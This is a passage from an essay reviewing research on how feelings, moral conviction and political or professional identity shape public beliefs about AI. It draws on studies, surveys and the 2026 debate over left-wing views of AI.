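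The label did change how long participants thought the story had taken to write, from about 148 minutes for the human author to about six for Claude. Participants with a low opinion of AI were also less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name than under a human name, while those with a high opinion showed no such difference. An average effect close to zero can therefore hide a penalty among some readers. However, Todasco and Cesare report this pattern only for recommendations, not for quality, and a reader who dislikes AI may refuse to recommend its stories on principle while admitting that they are good.

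In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), which used relationship advice, labelling the text as human-written or AI-written had no effect. Participants rated the AI-written advice above the human-written advice for overall quality, whichever label it carried, and thought it showed more understanding of the reader's situation. However, 31% of them failed a check on what the task had told them, and in the short-story experiment 14% could not recall who the author was supposed to be. A label can't influence people who overlook it, so these two studies may understate the effect of labels on readers who know and care where a text came from.

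People's opinion of a work's quality can also influence their guess about who made it. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who love a piece of AI-generated art tend to think that a person made it. One of its studies reanalyses data from 230 people who read ten poems, five by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson and five by ChatGPT, without being told who wrote them. They rated each poem before guessing whether its author was human. Someone who reasons this way could read many good AI poems and still believe that AI writes only bad ones, because they would credit the good ones to people. They would be misjudging which poems are evidence about AI, and may do so without disliking the technology.

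### People who know less and want it more

The studies so far treat a person's attitude to AI as a single scale from hostile to favourable. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, show that how much people want to use AI does not always match how capable they think it is. They compared people's AI literacy, meaning objective knowledge of how AI works and how people use it, with their receptivity, meaning how inclined they were to use AI. They measured literacy mostly with multiple-choice tests.

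In four polls, about two thirds to three quarters of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

The results were generally the opposite. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how much they would rely on a chatbot for four assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it to handing in its text unchanged. Students who got ten more questions right scored about half a point lower on that scale, on average. A comparison of 27 countries found a relationship in the same direction, as did a survey of how often 401 people had used AI tools in the previous six months.

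In a separate study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity, but they were slightly more interested in AI products. Tully and colleagues attribute this interest to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program can write a poem or predict which jokes will be funny are more likely to feel awe when it does, which makes them want to use it.

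The results do not show that enthusiasm for AI is mere ignorance. In the final study, the link reversed for tasks that do not seem to need distinctly human qualities, and people with more knowledge were keener on AI. The link is also a correlation, and some of the data are poor. Of the undergraduates, 42% failed an attention check, although excluding them did not change the significance of the result.

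### An error that needs no motive

People can also misjudge AI because they expect it to find the same things difficult as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured how hard each was by the share of people who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5. It answered 82% of them correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard a problem was for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it.

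Participants who had to predict the AI's results expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and about 65% of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Accurate predictions earned them a small bonus.

The same assumption affected how participants learned from ChatGPT's results. They estimated its chance of solving one hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and then estimated again. A failure lowered their estimates more if people find the failed problem easy, and a success raised them more if people find the solved problem hard. In Bayesian terms, participants used a likelihood ratio that suits people. Suppose a competent mathematician would miss a primary-school problem one time in fifty and an incompetent one would miss it one time in four. The mistake is then 12.5 times as likely if the mathematician is incompetent.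 But if a program misses one problem in five at every level of difficulty, a mistake on an easy problem should count against it no more than a mistake on a hard one.

This error can make people too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, successes on hard problems distorted people's views more than failures on easy ones did. They compared a problem that 10% of people fail with one that 80% fail. They estimated that solving the harder problem raised expectations by about 11 percentage points more than solving the easier one, while failing the easier problem lowered expectations by only about 5 points more than failing the harder one.

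Dreyfuss and Raux found a related effect outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but they showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which it had misunderstood the question. The answers in these conversations were all equally useless, but some of the misunderstandings were ones a person might make. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one, which is an understandable mistake, or recommend a brand of baby food, which is a strange one. The strange mistakes reduced parents' belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

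Making AI seem human can strengthen projection. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants repeatedly assign easy and hard problems to either a person or an AI system and see whether each choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the system had a name, "Morgan", and a human-like presentation, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything. When it was presented as a black box, only 15% did so, and more participants found the best policy. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

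People also project when they predict what an AI system will choose, as well as what it can solve. In the laboratory experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the decisions that OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to other people's decisions than to the model's.

The mathematics scores come from a 2023 model, but the finding about people depends only on AI's strengths and weaknesses continuing to differ from people's. Raux gave a newer example in MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025): a system may solve some of the world's hardest math problems yet miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry".

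Someone who concludes from the miscounted letter that the system cannot reason may not want it to fail, and someone who concludes from the mathematics that it can do any office job may not own shares in its maker. If projection explains these conclusions, people who like AI and people who dislike it should both read too much into the miscounted letter. If motivated reasoning explains them, people who dislike AI should give more weight to the letter, and people who like it should give more weight to the mathematics.

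## Emotion and moral conviction about AI

When Rosenberg explains doubt about AI as grief, he assumes that an emotion can decide what people believe about a technology. Psychologists have studied two ways something like this could happen. A general good or bad feeling may influence several separate judgements at once. A person may also come to see AI as a matter of right and wrong, which psychologists call moralisation. Evidence that AI is useful may then no longer change their opinion of it.

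### The affect heuristic

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge each property of something by their general feeling about it, instead of assessing each one separately. Suppose someone answering a survey has to rate how risky it is to let AI diagnose patients. A careful answer would need error rates and the harm that each error does, which few people know. This person feels uneasy about the idea, so they rate the risk as high. When they then rate how useful AI diagnosis is, they give it a low rating because of the same unease. Someone who finds the idea exciting gives the opposite answers. Across many people, perceived risk and benefit therefore move in opposite directions, even if the real dangers and advantages go together, as they do with many powerful drugs.

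In 2000, the psychologist Melissa Finucane and colleagues described a shortcut in which people judge a technology's risks and benefits by how they feel about it. People who see more benefit in a technology tend to see less risk, and the team's experiments found that this pattern was stronger when people had to answer quickly. Information about benefits alone also changed how risky people thought a technology was. Such experiments are needed because the correlation could arise without the shortcut. A diagnostic system that makes few mistakes is both safer and more useful than one that makes many, so if two people disagree only about its error rate, the one who expects fewer errors will see less risk and more benefit, whatever either of them feels about it.

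Recent surveys about AI have mostly measured the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts each rated 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71, such as "AI promotes innovation" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Members of the public who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. Among the experts, the correlation was only −0.30. Experts may rely less on an overall feeling, or they may know more cases in which risk and benefit go together. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used the same public sample but compared the statements instead of the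 people, and found that statements rated as riskier also tended to be rated as less useful (−0.52).

The pattern is weaker in China. Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, analysed interviews with 6,617 adults from a national household survey. People who were generally inclined to trust automated systems saw slightly more benefit in AI but also slightly more risk, whereas a single good feeling about AI would lower perceived risk. Those who believed such systems were meant to serve people's interests did see less risk, as the heuristic predicts. Respondents who saw more risk were, if anything, a little more willing to accept AI (a correlation of 0.11). *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* also reports a positive link between perceived risk and a favourable attitude to medical AI.

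### Five qualities that predict acceptance

People also object to AI for reasons that have little to do with risk or benefit. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) studied how 589 Americans judged 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each participant saw 12 of these, ticked which of five qualities applied to each, and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

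| Quality | Use that participants ticked most often | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | Letting AI make decisions about launching conventional weapons | 97% |
| Creates benefit | Using AI for tedious tasks | 87% |
| Dishonest | Deliberately training AI on biased data | 95% |
| Unnatural | Having a romantic relationship with an AI robot | 97% |
| Reduces accountability | Justifying personal decisions by citing AI advice | 81% |

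Eriksson and colleagues predicted each use's average rating from a model fitted to the other 99 uses. The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in these ratings, while risk and benefit alone predicted only 69.6%.

The 91.4% describes averages, which are much easier to predict than one person's opinion. Differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. The same participants ticked the qualities and rated acceptability, so those who already disliked a use may have ticked anything that sounded bad. To check this, the researchers gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, and the qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation. General dislike may therefore explain part of the original result, but probably not all of it.

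Benefit depends more directly than the other four qualities on whether the system works. A person who considers a romance with a robot unnatural may think so no matter how well the robot converses, so a low acceptability rating doesn't necessarily reflect an opinion about capability.

### Opposition that benefits would not change

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, reports four studies of how much resistance to AI is moral. The researchers began with the language of American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, 69,890 of them according to a summary by one of the team, reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. They found AI moralised at levels comparable to genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and vaccines, and the summary ranks it above both. Moral language surged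 after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Headlines are indirect evidence of what the public thinks, because a headline about a fraud carried out with AI may contain moral language whatever its readers think of the technology.

The team then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Opponents were always a minority, from 6% to 44%. Most of them gave answers that psychologists treat as marks of moral conviction:

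- **Insensitivity to consequences:** their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial.
- **Insensitivity to quantity:** the amount of use or harm makes no difference to whether it is wrong.
- **Universalism:** the judgement holds for everyone, everywhere.

"Most opponents" can still be a small share of the public. A bare majority of opponents would be about 3% of everyone surveyed where 6% were opposed, and about 22% where 44% were opposed.

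Participants' moral views of AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions were so closely linked that a single latent factor, an underlying variable inferred from many answers, described them best. Someone who moralised AI art was likely to moralise AI legal tools too. The researchers interpret this as a general moral sentiment rather than a separate weighing of risks and benefits for each use. But a person could also reach all four verdicts by applying one principle, such as that companies had no right to build these systems from other people's work. The single factor is compatible with the wide differences that Eriksson and colleagues found between uses, because it describes how people differ from one another. Someone more hostile than average to every use may still find robot romance worse than legal software.

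In the last study, participants from earlier surveys returned 75 and 573 days later for a grading task in which they could use AI. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used it 42% less, even when it would have benefited them. The surveys came first, so the task cannot have produced the moral answers. But the result is still a correlation, and people who moralise AI may use it less because they have less practice with it or expect it to grade badly.

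### Refusal on principle

Refusing AI whatever its benefits is a coherent moral position, and people who hold it need not be wrong about what AI can do. A vegetarian who objects to killing animals does not have to deny that meat is nourishing. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey about military AI in nine countries, some questions were designed to isolate this kind of objection. Participants said whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that their use is morally unacceptable. None of these statements concerns how well the weapons perform or how many civilians they would spare, so someone could agree with all three and still think that such weapons hit their targets more reliably than soldiers do.

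Opponents in the moralisation studies who would oppose AI even if it proved beneficial have likewise stated a view about what people ought to do, without saying whether AI is beneficial. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) grants that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to moralise things.

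### Are the practical objections rationalisations?

Opponents with moral objections typically defended them in practical terms. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* interpreted its survey results as support for the idea that moral intuitions precede and guide reasoning. The summary on Marginal Revolution says more bluntly that if someone gives three reasons against AI and each fails under mild scrutiny, "you're probably not watching someone think. You're watching someone feel."

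This may be true of many people, but the evidence does not establish it. Suppose a teacher objects to a chatbot because it makes mistakes, because its maker used books without permission and because colleagues may lose their jobs to it. If each reason is enough on its own, the teacher should still object after learning that the chatbot rarely makes mistakes. A teacher who was rationalising would also still object, so an onlooker could not tell the difference. Researchers could test for it by asking people beforehand how much each reason matters and what they would think without it, much as Lilley and Wheaton did for political issues. If the jobs became more important to the teacher only after the point about mistakes had failed, that would suggest rationalisation.

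People may also choose practical arguments because they expect those arguments to persuade others. A pacifist who argues that a weapon costs too much is not deceiving themselves about why they oppose it. When a survey asks people whether their view would change if AI proved beneficial, they may say no because they doubt the premise or want to show how strongly they feel. The grading task partly answers this last objection, since participants who avoided AI gave up a real advantage.

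An enthusiast can change reasons just as easily, defending a product first as accurate, then as quick and finally as certain to improve. The researchers have attitudes too. Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory produced the moralisation studies, introduced Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026) by complaining that otherwise smart people "lose their minds" when anyone praises AI. His attitude is a fair reason to separate the survey results from the researchers' interpretation of them.

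### From moral rejection to beliefs about capability

If moral rejection led people to underrate what AI can do, that would matter a great deal to the debate about AI's limits, but the evidence that it does is thin and mostly indirect. PsyPost's *People believe their moral traits are too distinct for AI to judge* (2023) describes a study of AI that would score people's moral traits, such as loyalty or racism. Of 446 British participants, 40% found such scoring unacceptable and 26% found it acceptable. Participants who expected the scoring to be less accurate also found it less acceptable. Their disapproval may have lowered their estimates of its accuracy, but expecting a system to misjudge people is also a good reason to disapprove of it.

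A more suggestive result comes from the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, which compared how people who accepted a use of AI and people who rejected it perceived its qualities. Across the 100 uses, the two groups largely agreed about which were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed about which benefited anyone (0.20). Benefit is the quality that depends most on whether a system works, and perceptions of it were the most closely linked to approval. If moral rejection distorts a factual judgement, judgements of benefit are a likely place to find the distortion. But people who see no benefit in a use have less reason to accept it, so the influence could run the other way.

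Brauner and colleagues came closer to asking about capability when they had participants estimate how likely each development was within ten years. Among the public, these estimates had almost no correlation with how positively people rated the developments (0.04). Among the experts the correlation was 0.39, so those who liked the developments more also tended to think them more likely. This could reflect wishful thinking, but experts who have watched systems succeed may also have good reason for both optimism and approval. The public result suggests no wishful thinking, but it may hide a bias because the list mixed abilities with harms such as misuse by criminals. Someone who dislikes AI might overestimate the harms and underestimate the abilities, and the two errors would cancel out in their average.

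The German experiments with data tables, described in the previous section, did show that attitudes affected answers about performance. But they measured general attitudes to AI rather than moral conviction, and a person can dislike a technology without thinking it wrong. A direct test would measure people's moral conviction, then pay them for accurately predicting how a named model will score on particular tasks.

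### Moral messages and compromise

*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) shows that the wording of a criticism can make people's attitudes more or less rooted in moral conviction. American participants read about police surveillance technology in the first experiment (2,151 people) and about hiring algorithms in the other two (1,590 and 1,015). Each person was randomly given a neutral description, a moral argument against the technology (about harm, bias or lost freedom) or a practical one (about expense and inefficiency).

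Both kinds of argument reduced support for the technology by similar amounts, 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. They had opposite effects on moral conviction, meaning how far participants felt their position rested on basic beliefs about right and wrong. The moral arguments raised it by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations, while the practical arguments lowered it by 0.10 to 0.20, although the drop in the surveillance experiment was not statistically significant.

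Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured willingness to compromise only in the last experiment. In a game, participants negotiated with someone who held the opposite view about a hiring algorithm. They could choose among six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and earned real money only if both players chose the same one. Participants who had read the moral argument conceded less than those who had read the neutral description, but only by 0.16 of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the neutral description would concede more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The moral argument also made people more willing to support a political candidate who refused to compromise. Several other measures showed no clear difference between the groups.

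Moral arguments aroused more anger and disgust than the neutral description did, and people who felt more disgust also reported stronger moral conviction. Fear had no such link to conviction, which is weak evidence against the idea that moral opposition to these technologies is really fear. Both the moral and the practical arguments made the technology seem riskier, even though the practical one was about expense and inefficiency. The affect heuristic predicts this, since a bad impression from one fact should spread to other judgements. But readers might also have judged the technology riskier by reasoning that, for example, an inefficient hiring algorithm will turn away good applicants.

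A moral argument can be accurate. Hiring algorithms can discriminate, for example, and that is a fact about how they perform. The experiments suggest that critics who describe such a fault as an injustice will persuade about as many people as critics who describe a practical drawback, but will leave them somewhat less willing to compromise on what to do about it.

### Enthusiasm

Researchers have examined moral enthusiasm for AI much less closely than moral opposition to it. The results on insensitivity to consequences concern opponents. Researchers could also ask supporters whether they would still favour AI if it did more harm than good. Some might say yes, for example because they think nobody has the right to restrict research. Kodapanakkal and colleagues likewise used only arguments against technology. An argument that delaying AI is immoral because delay costs lives might harden its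 readers' views just as much.

In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore found that people who were more positive about AI trusted its moral verdicts more, were more willing to act on them and considered them fairer. People also gave more weight to verdicts that agreed with what they already believed. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, participants with more experience of a particular use of AI tended to see more benefit in it and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness. Experience may have taught them that their worries were exaggerated, or those who worried least may have been the first to try it.

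A good impression of one quality can also spread to another. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett discuss the unspoken assumption that a more intelligent AI system will also be more moral. A system can become more intelligent without gaining good aims. An enthusiast who trusts a model's motives because it is brilliant at mathematics makes the same kind of mistake as a critic who doubts its mathematics because its maker behaved badly.

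## Political and professional identity

What people say about AI can show others which side they are on. Identity-protective reasoning is a form of motivated reasoning in which people accept or reject a factual claim because of what it signals about their group. They favor the conclusion that keeps them in good standing with friends, colleagues or political allies.

Suppose an illustrator privately suspects that an image generator has become good at book covers. Saying so would not affect how the technology develops, but the illustrator might lose friends over it. An employee of the generator's maker who suspects that its covers are poor is in a similar position. If they only keep quiet, their judgement is unaffected. Their reasoning becomes identity-protective when the social risk changes what they believe, for example because the illustrator looks for faults in good covers and the employee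 makes excuses for bad ones.

### Kahan's nanotechnology experiment

The model case concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, at a time when few people had taken sides on it. In December 2006 Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues surveyed 1,862 Americans about the technology and scored them on two scales of cultural values (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*). One scale runs from individualists, who want people and markets left alone, to communitarians, who distrust the pursuit of self-interest. The other runs from hierarchs, who respect established authority, to egalitarians, who object to inequality.

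About 1,500 participants read only a short definition of nanotechnology. About 350 also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles. All of them rated the technology from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks):

| Group | Average rating, definition only | Average rating, both paragraphs |
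|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

After reading the same two paragraphs, participants with different values moved apart in their views. The shifts were small, at most 0.16 of a point, and every group in the table still leaned towards benefit on average. Liberals and conservatives also diverged, but the change in the gap between Republicans and Democrats was too small to distinguish from chance.

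Values seem to have shaped enthusiasm for nanotechnology as much as worry about it. Of the participants who already knew something about the technology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. These people were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and nuclear power, a difference that knowing about nanotechnology cannot explain. Braman and colleagues concluded that an individualistic outlook led people both to learn about the technology and to like it. According to a brief from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), a second experiment suggested that the public's reaction to experts depends more on the values experts seem to hold than on what they know.

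These results do not show that anyone was protecting an identity. Communitarians may already have doubted that companies would control the risks, and honest reasoning from that doubt would also have led them to a gloomier reading of the same paragraphs. Participants also rated nanotechnology's risks and benefits, not what it can do.

A later claim by Kahan has less support. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, he and his colleagues reported that people who were good with numbers were the most likely to handle politically charged data in a biased way. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* describes a study that found motivated reasoning in general but no extra bias among the numerate. In emails that a statistics blog printed as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that the study's sample differed from his in size and in its range of numerical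 skill and ideology. But *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four other studies that did not find the effect, and one from 2023 that did not find it even after taking such objections into account. The evidence gives little reason to think that highly educated critics of AI, or highly skilled engineers, are more prone to this bias than other people.

### The 2026 dispute over the left

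In February 2026 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that left-wing intellectuals had stopped treating AI's abilities as an open question. He quoted four magazines, including The Nation and n+1, that described language models as mere word predictors or pattern matchers, and the novelist Cory Doctorow, who called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans traced this view to Bender, who holds that a system trained only on text cannot, in principle, learn meaning. He wrote that many people who repeat the view think they are talking about measured capabilities and don't realise they have taken a philosophical position.

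He compares them with climate sceptics who pointed out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. The figure is correct, but it doesn't show that the gas has little effect. Like Mounk, he thinks the same is true of the claim that a model only predicts the next word. This is a fair answer to people who infer from how a model works that it must be weak, but not to critics who report particular failures.

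Kagan-Kans also describes social pressure. When Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who writes about AI, said he would post less about it on the social network Bluesky, a left-wing journalist suggested chasing him "off the goddamn earth too". In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of academics and students at Boston University, called opposition to AI an "identity signal" that communicates moral seriousness and solidarity. They said that anyone who breaks with the consensus invites a pile-on.

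Neither essay measures how common these attitudes are, and honest reasoning could produce much of what they describe. Kagan-Kans reports that researchers who expected rapid progress tended to leave universities for companies, which had the computing power they needed. People who trusted academics therefore heard mostly from doubters, and may have become doubtful for that reason alone. Kumar and colleagues also think it "probably rational" to adopt criticisms that one's social circle endorses. The case for identity protection would be stronger if left-wing readers were found to reject a test result more often when accepting it would set them apart from their allies.

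Some of the replies hardly touched on capability. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, the journalist Brian Merchant argued that left-wing criticism had helped to turn the American public against AI. He cited the actors' and screenwriters' strikes of 2023, local campaigns against data centres and support for state laws. Winning those fights did not depend on how well the technology worked. Merchant does not deny that it works, and told the Carnegie Endowment in an interview that there was little dispute about AI's ability to write code. He also suspected that people accused the left of ignorance to change the terms of the debate, which is another claim about motives.

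Gita Jackson replied in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* that leftists love high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines. Jackson says they object to who profits from AI and whose work it threatens, and that objection would stand however capable the systems were. But Jackson also calls the models "fancy pattern-matching machines" that cannot reason and says they frequently miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". These are the kind of claims about AI's limits that Kagan-Kans complained about. Jackson is right that Kagan-Kans gave no evidence when suggesting that models build representations of the world. Still, billions of simple operations together can do what one of them cannot, and anyone can repeat the strawberry test on a current model.

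The technology industry's past failures are only indirect evidence about what AI can do. Diehl writes in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected* that the industry earned its distrust with cryptocurrency, the metaverse and other ventures that failed to deliver or did harm. That record is a good reason to be skeptical when a company announces something new, but it should count for little against tests run by outsiders. Diehl considers it an overcorrection to say that AI has "no uses", since programmers and office workers plainly use it.

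Left-wing critics say that AI cannot do people's jobs and that bosses are replacing people with it. Both claims can be true, because a manager can replace a good worker with a bad program, as Doctorow warns, though Kagan-Kans finds them contradictory. Someone can also expect both a financial bubble and powerful AI, as the left-wing economist Varoufakis (2026) does in *Can we escape AI slavery?*

In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, which campaigns on technology policy in California, mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. She agrees that many people on the left do not think AI is a world-shaking technology, but argues that whether they are right "doesn't really matter" politically, because AI is already reshaping society. She asks the left for a political programme, and her case for one does not depend on settling how capable the systems are.

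### What surveys by party show

Kagan-Kans was writing about intellectuals, and he thought left-of-centre politicians took AI more seriously. Surveys of the American public show a recent party gap that has changed direction. From 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the parties were level, according to the Pew Research Center. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% to 51% since 2021, while among Republicans it had fallen by 9 percentage points since 2023. In February 2026 RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) still described the parties as holding largely the same views on AI.

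Later polls found clearer differences. In May, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of development, and Harris asked how opinions had changed, in a poll reported by Axios (2026). In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked which country was ahead. In September, YouGov asked about risk (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026), and the AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

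| Poll in 2026 | Statement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% |
| Labow, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| YouGov, September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Axios, May | My opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | 35% | 44% |
| Pew Research Center, June | The US is ahead of China in AI | 9% | 17% |

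American attitudes to AI now divide moderately along party lines. The gap between the parties on the pace of development was 9 points in May and 22 in September, but different organisations ran the two polls, so opinion may not have changed by that much. Democrats and Republicans rated AI companies about equally in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026), but two years later Democrats viewed them far less favourably.

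Supporters of the two parties still agree on much about AI. Most people in both parties think it is developing too fast, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most in both want the government to protect workers. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), independents were slightly more negative about AI than Democrats were. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. The Fox poll put the Democrats slightly ahead on handling AI, while a New York Times/Siena poll put the Republicans slightly ahead, as Rothschild (2026) describes in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party.

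People who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead.

None of these polls shows that beliefs about capability follow party lines. Pew's question about China comes closest, but it compares two countries, and more people in each party named China as the leader than named the US. A Democrat who considers AI's risks very serious may think AI is powerful or may fear its mistakes. Still, three quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, which would be odd if they generally believed it was fake.

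The change of direction is also hard to explain by left-wing values alone, since they did not reverse between 2021 and 2026. Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some Republicans.

*Algorithm Aversion is Motivated* (Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina, 2025) reports an experiment in which both liberals and conservatives favoured AI in policymaking more when it could change a policy they disliked. Liberals were more willing to accept AI as a policy adviser, and thought it more impartial, when the policy in question leaned conservative. Conservatives responded the same way when the policy leaned liberal.

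Someone reasoning honestly might do this too, because anyone who thinks a policy is bad will expect a fair adviser to change it. But that person should also welcome other fair advisers, whereas the effect seemed specific to AI. Cornil and colleagues measured whether people accepted AI and considered it impartial, not how well they thought it could do the work. If the result carries over to public opinion, people's enthusiasm for AI will depend partly on whose plans they expect it to disrupt.

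### Professions whose standing is at stake

A profession can matter to its members as much as a political party does. Kumar and colleagues argue that AI may make the skills of academics, writers and artists cheap and abundant, and so lower these professionals' status as well as their income. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. They accept, however, that professionals are also experts on the institutions AI may damage.

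Their own judgement of AI may be out of date too. They criticised opponents for relying on experience with old models, but they wrote that models on their own were "incapable of cutting-edge research". That is hard to reconcile with Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, although Claude worked with a mathematician.

Professionals often complain about AI without denying that it is capable. A historian who commented on Kagan-Kans's essay wrote that scholars in the humanities worry mainly about education, because students get the calculator before they have learned to add. The historian also often hears that ChatGPT gets everything wrong, and calls this "cope". This is one person's impression, but both attitudes could easily exist in the same department. Visual artists who say that clients now use image generators instead of hiring them likewise concede that the images are good enough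 for those clients, though the clients may be accepting worse work because it costs less.

AI also threatens programmers' standing, yet Diehl calls their widespread use of coding assistants undeniable. One reason may be that programmers can quickly test code, whether a person or an AI wrote it, while illustrators have no similar test to settle disagreements about a picture. Identity probably has more influence on opinions about AI where no such test exists, though only a comparison of professions could show this.

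Mathematicians can check a proof without asking who wrote it. Even where no such check exists, people who fear for their professional standing may not dismiss AI, since that fear could just as easily make them overestimate what it can do.

### Identity among enthusiasts and the risk-concerned

People who build AI and people who warn about it also belong to groups. Kagan-Kans thinks the departure of optimists from universities has probably made industry too optimistic about the pace of progress and academia too sceptical. An engineer at an AI company who expects progress to stall has to disagree with colleagues about the purpose of their work. Kumar and colleagues suspect that executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman believe their own exaggerations. Diehl goes further and describes industry figures who see themselves as exceptional people destined to drive progress, but offers no direct evidence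 that they do.

People who worry about AI risk can also have an identity at stake. Merchant describes Transformer, which published Kagan-Kans's essay, as an effective altruist newsletter. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members fear that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. If progress stalled, someone who had built a career and friendships around that fear should be relieved, but might also be embarrassed. That would give them a reason to look for faults in reports of a stall, just as an opponent of AI has a reason to look for faults in a new success. This possible motive doesn't answer Kagan-Kans's argument, just as the label "identity signal" doesn't answer Jackson's.

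These loyalties can cut across party lines. Bracy attended a Future of Life Institute conference on "Pro-Human AI", where participants ranged from allies of Bernie Sanders on the left to allies of Steve Bannon on the right. They wrote a joint declaration on how to govern AI. Their agreement suggests that concern about AI is not simply a sign of loyalty to one party. But the participants probably shared that concern before they came, and belonging to the new alliance could itself become an identity.

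Diehl observes that the most critical and the most enthusiastic social media posts about AI attract approval from one side and angry replies from the other, which makes them more visible. Someone who reads only such posts will overestimate how many people hold extreme views, and may mistake what people say in front of their group for what those people believe. Researchers could test whether the two differ by asking AI engineers, safety researchers and critical academics to judge the same test result, with a random half of each group answering in private and the rest in front of colleagues.

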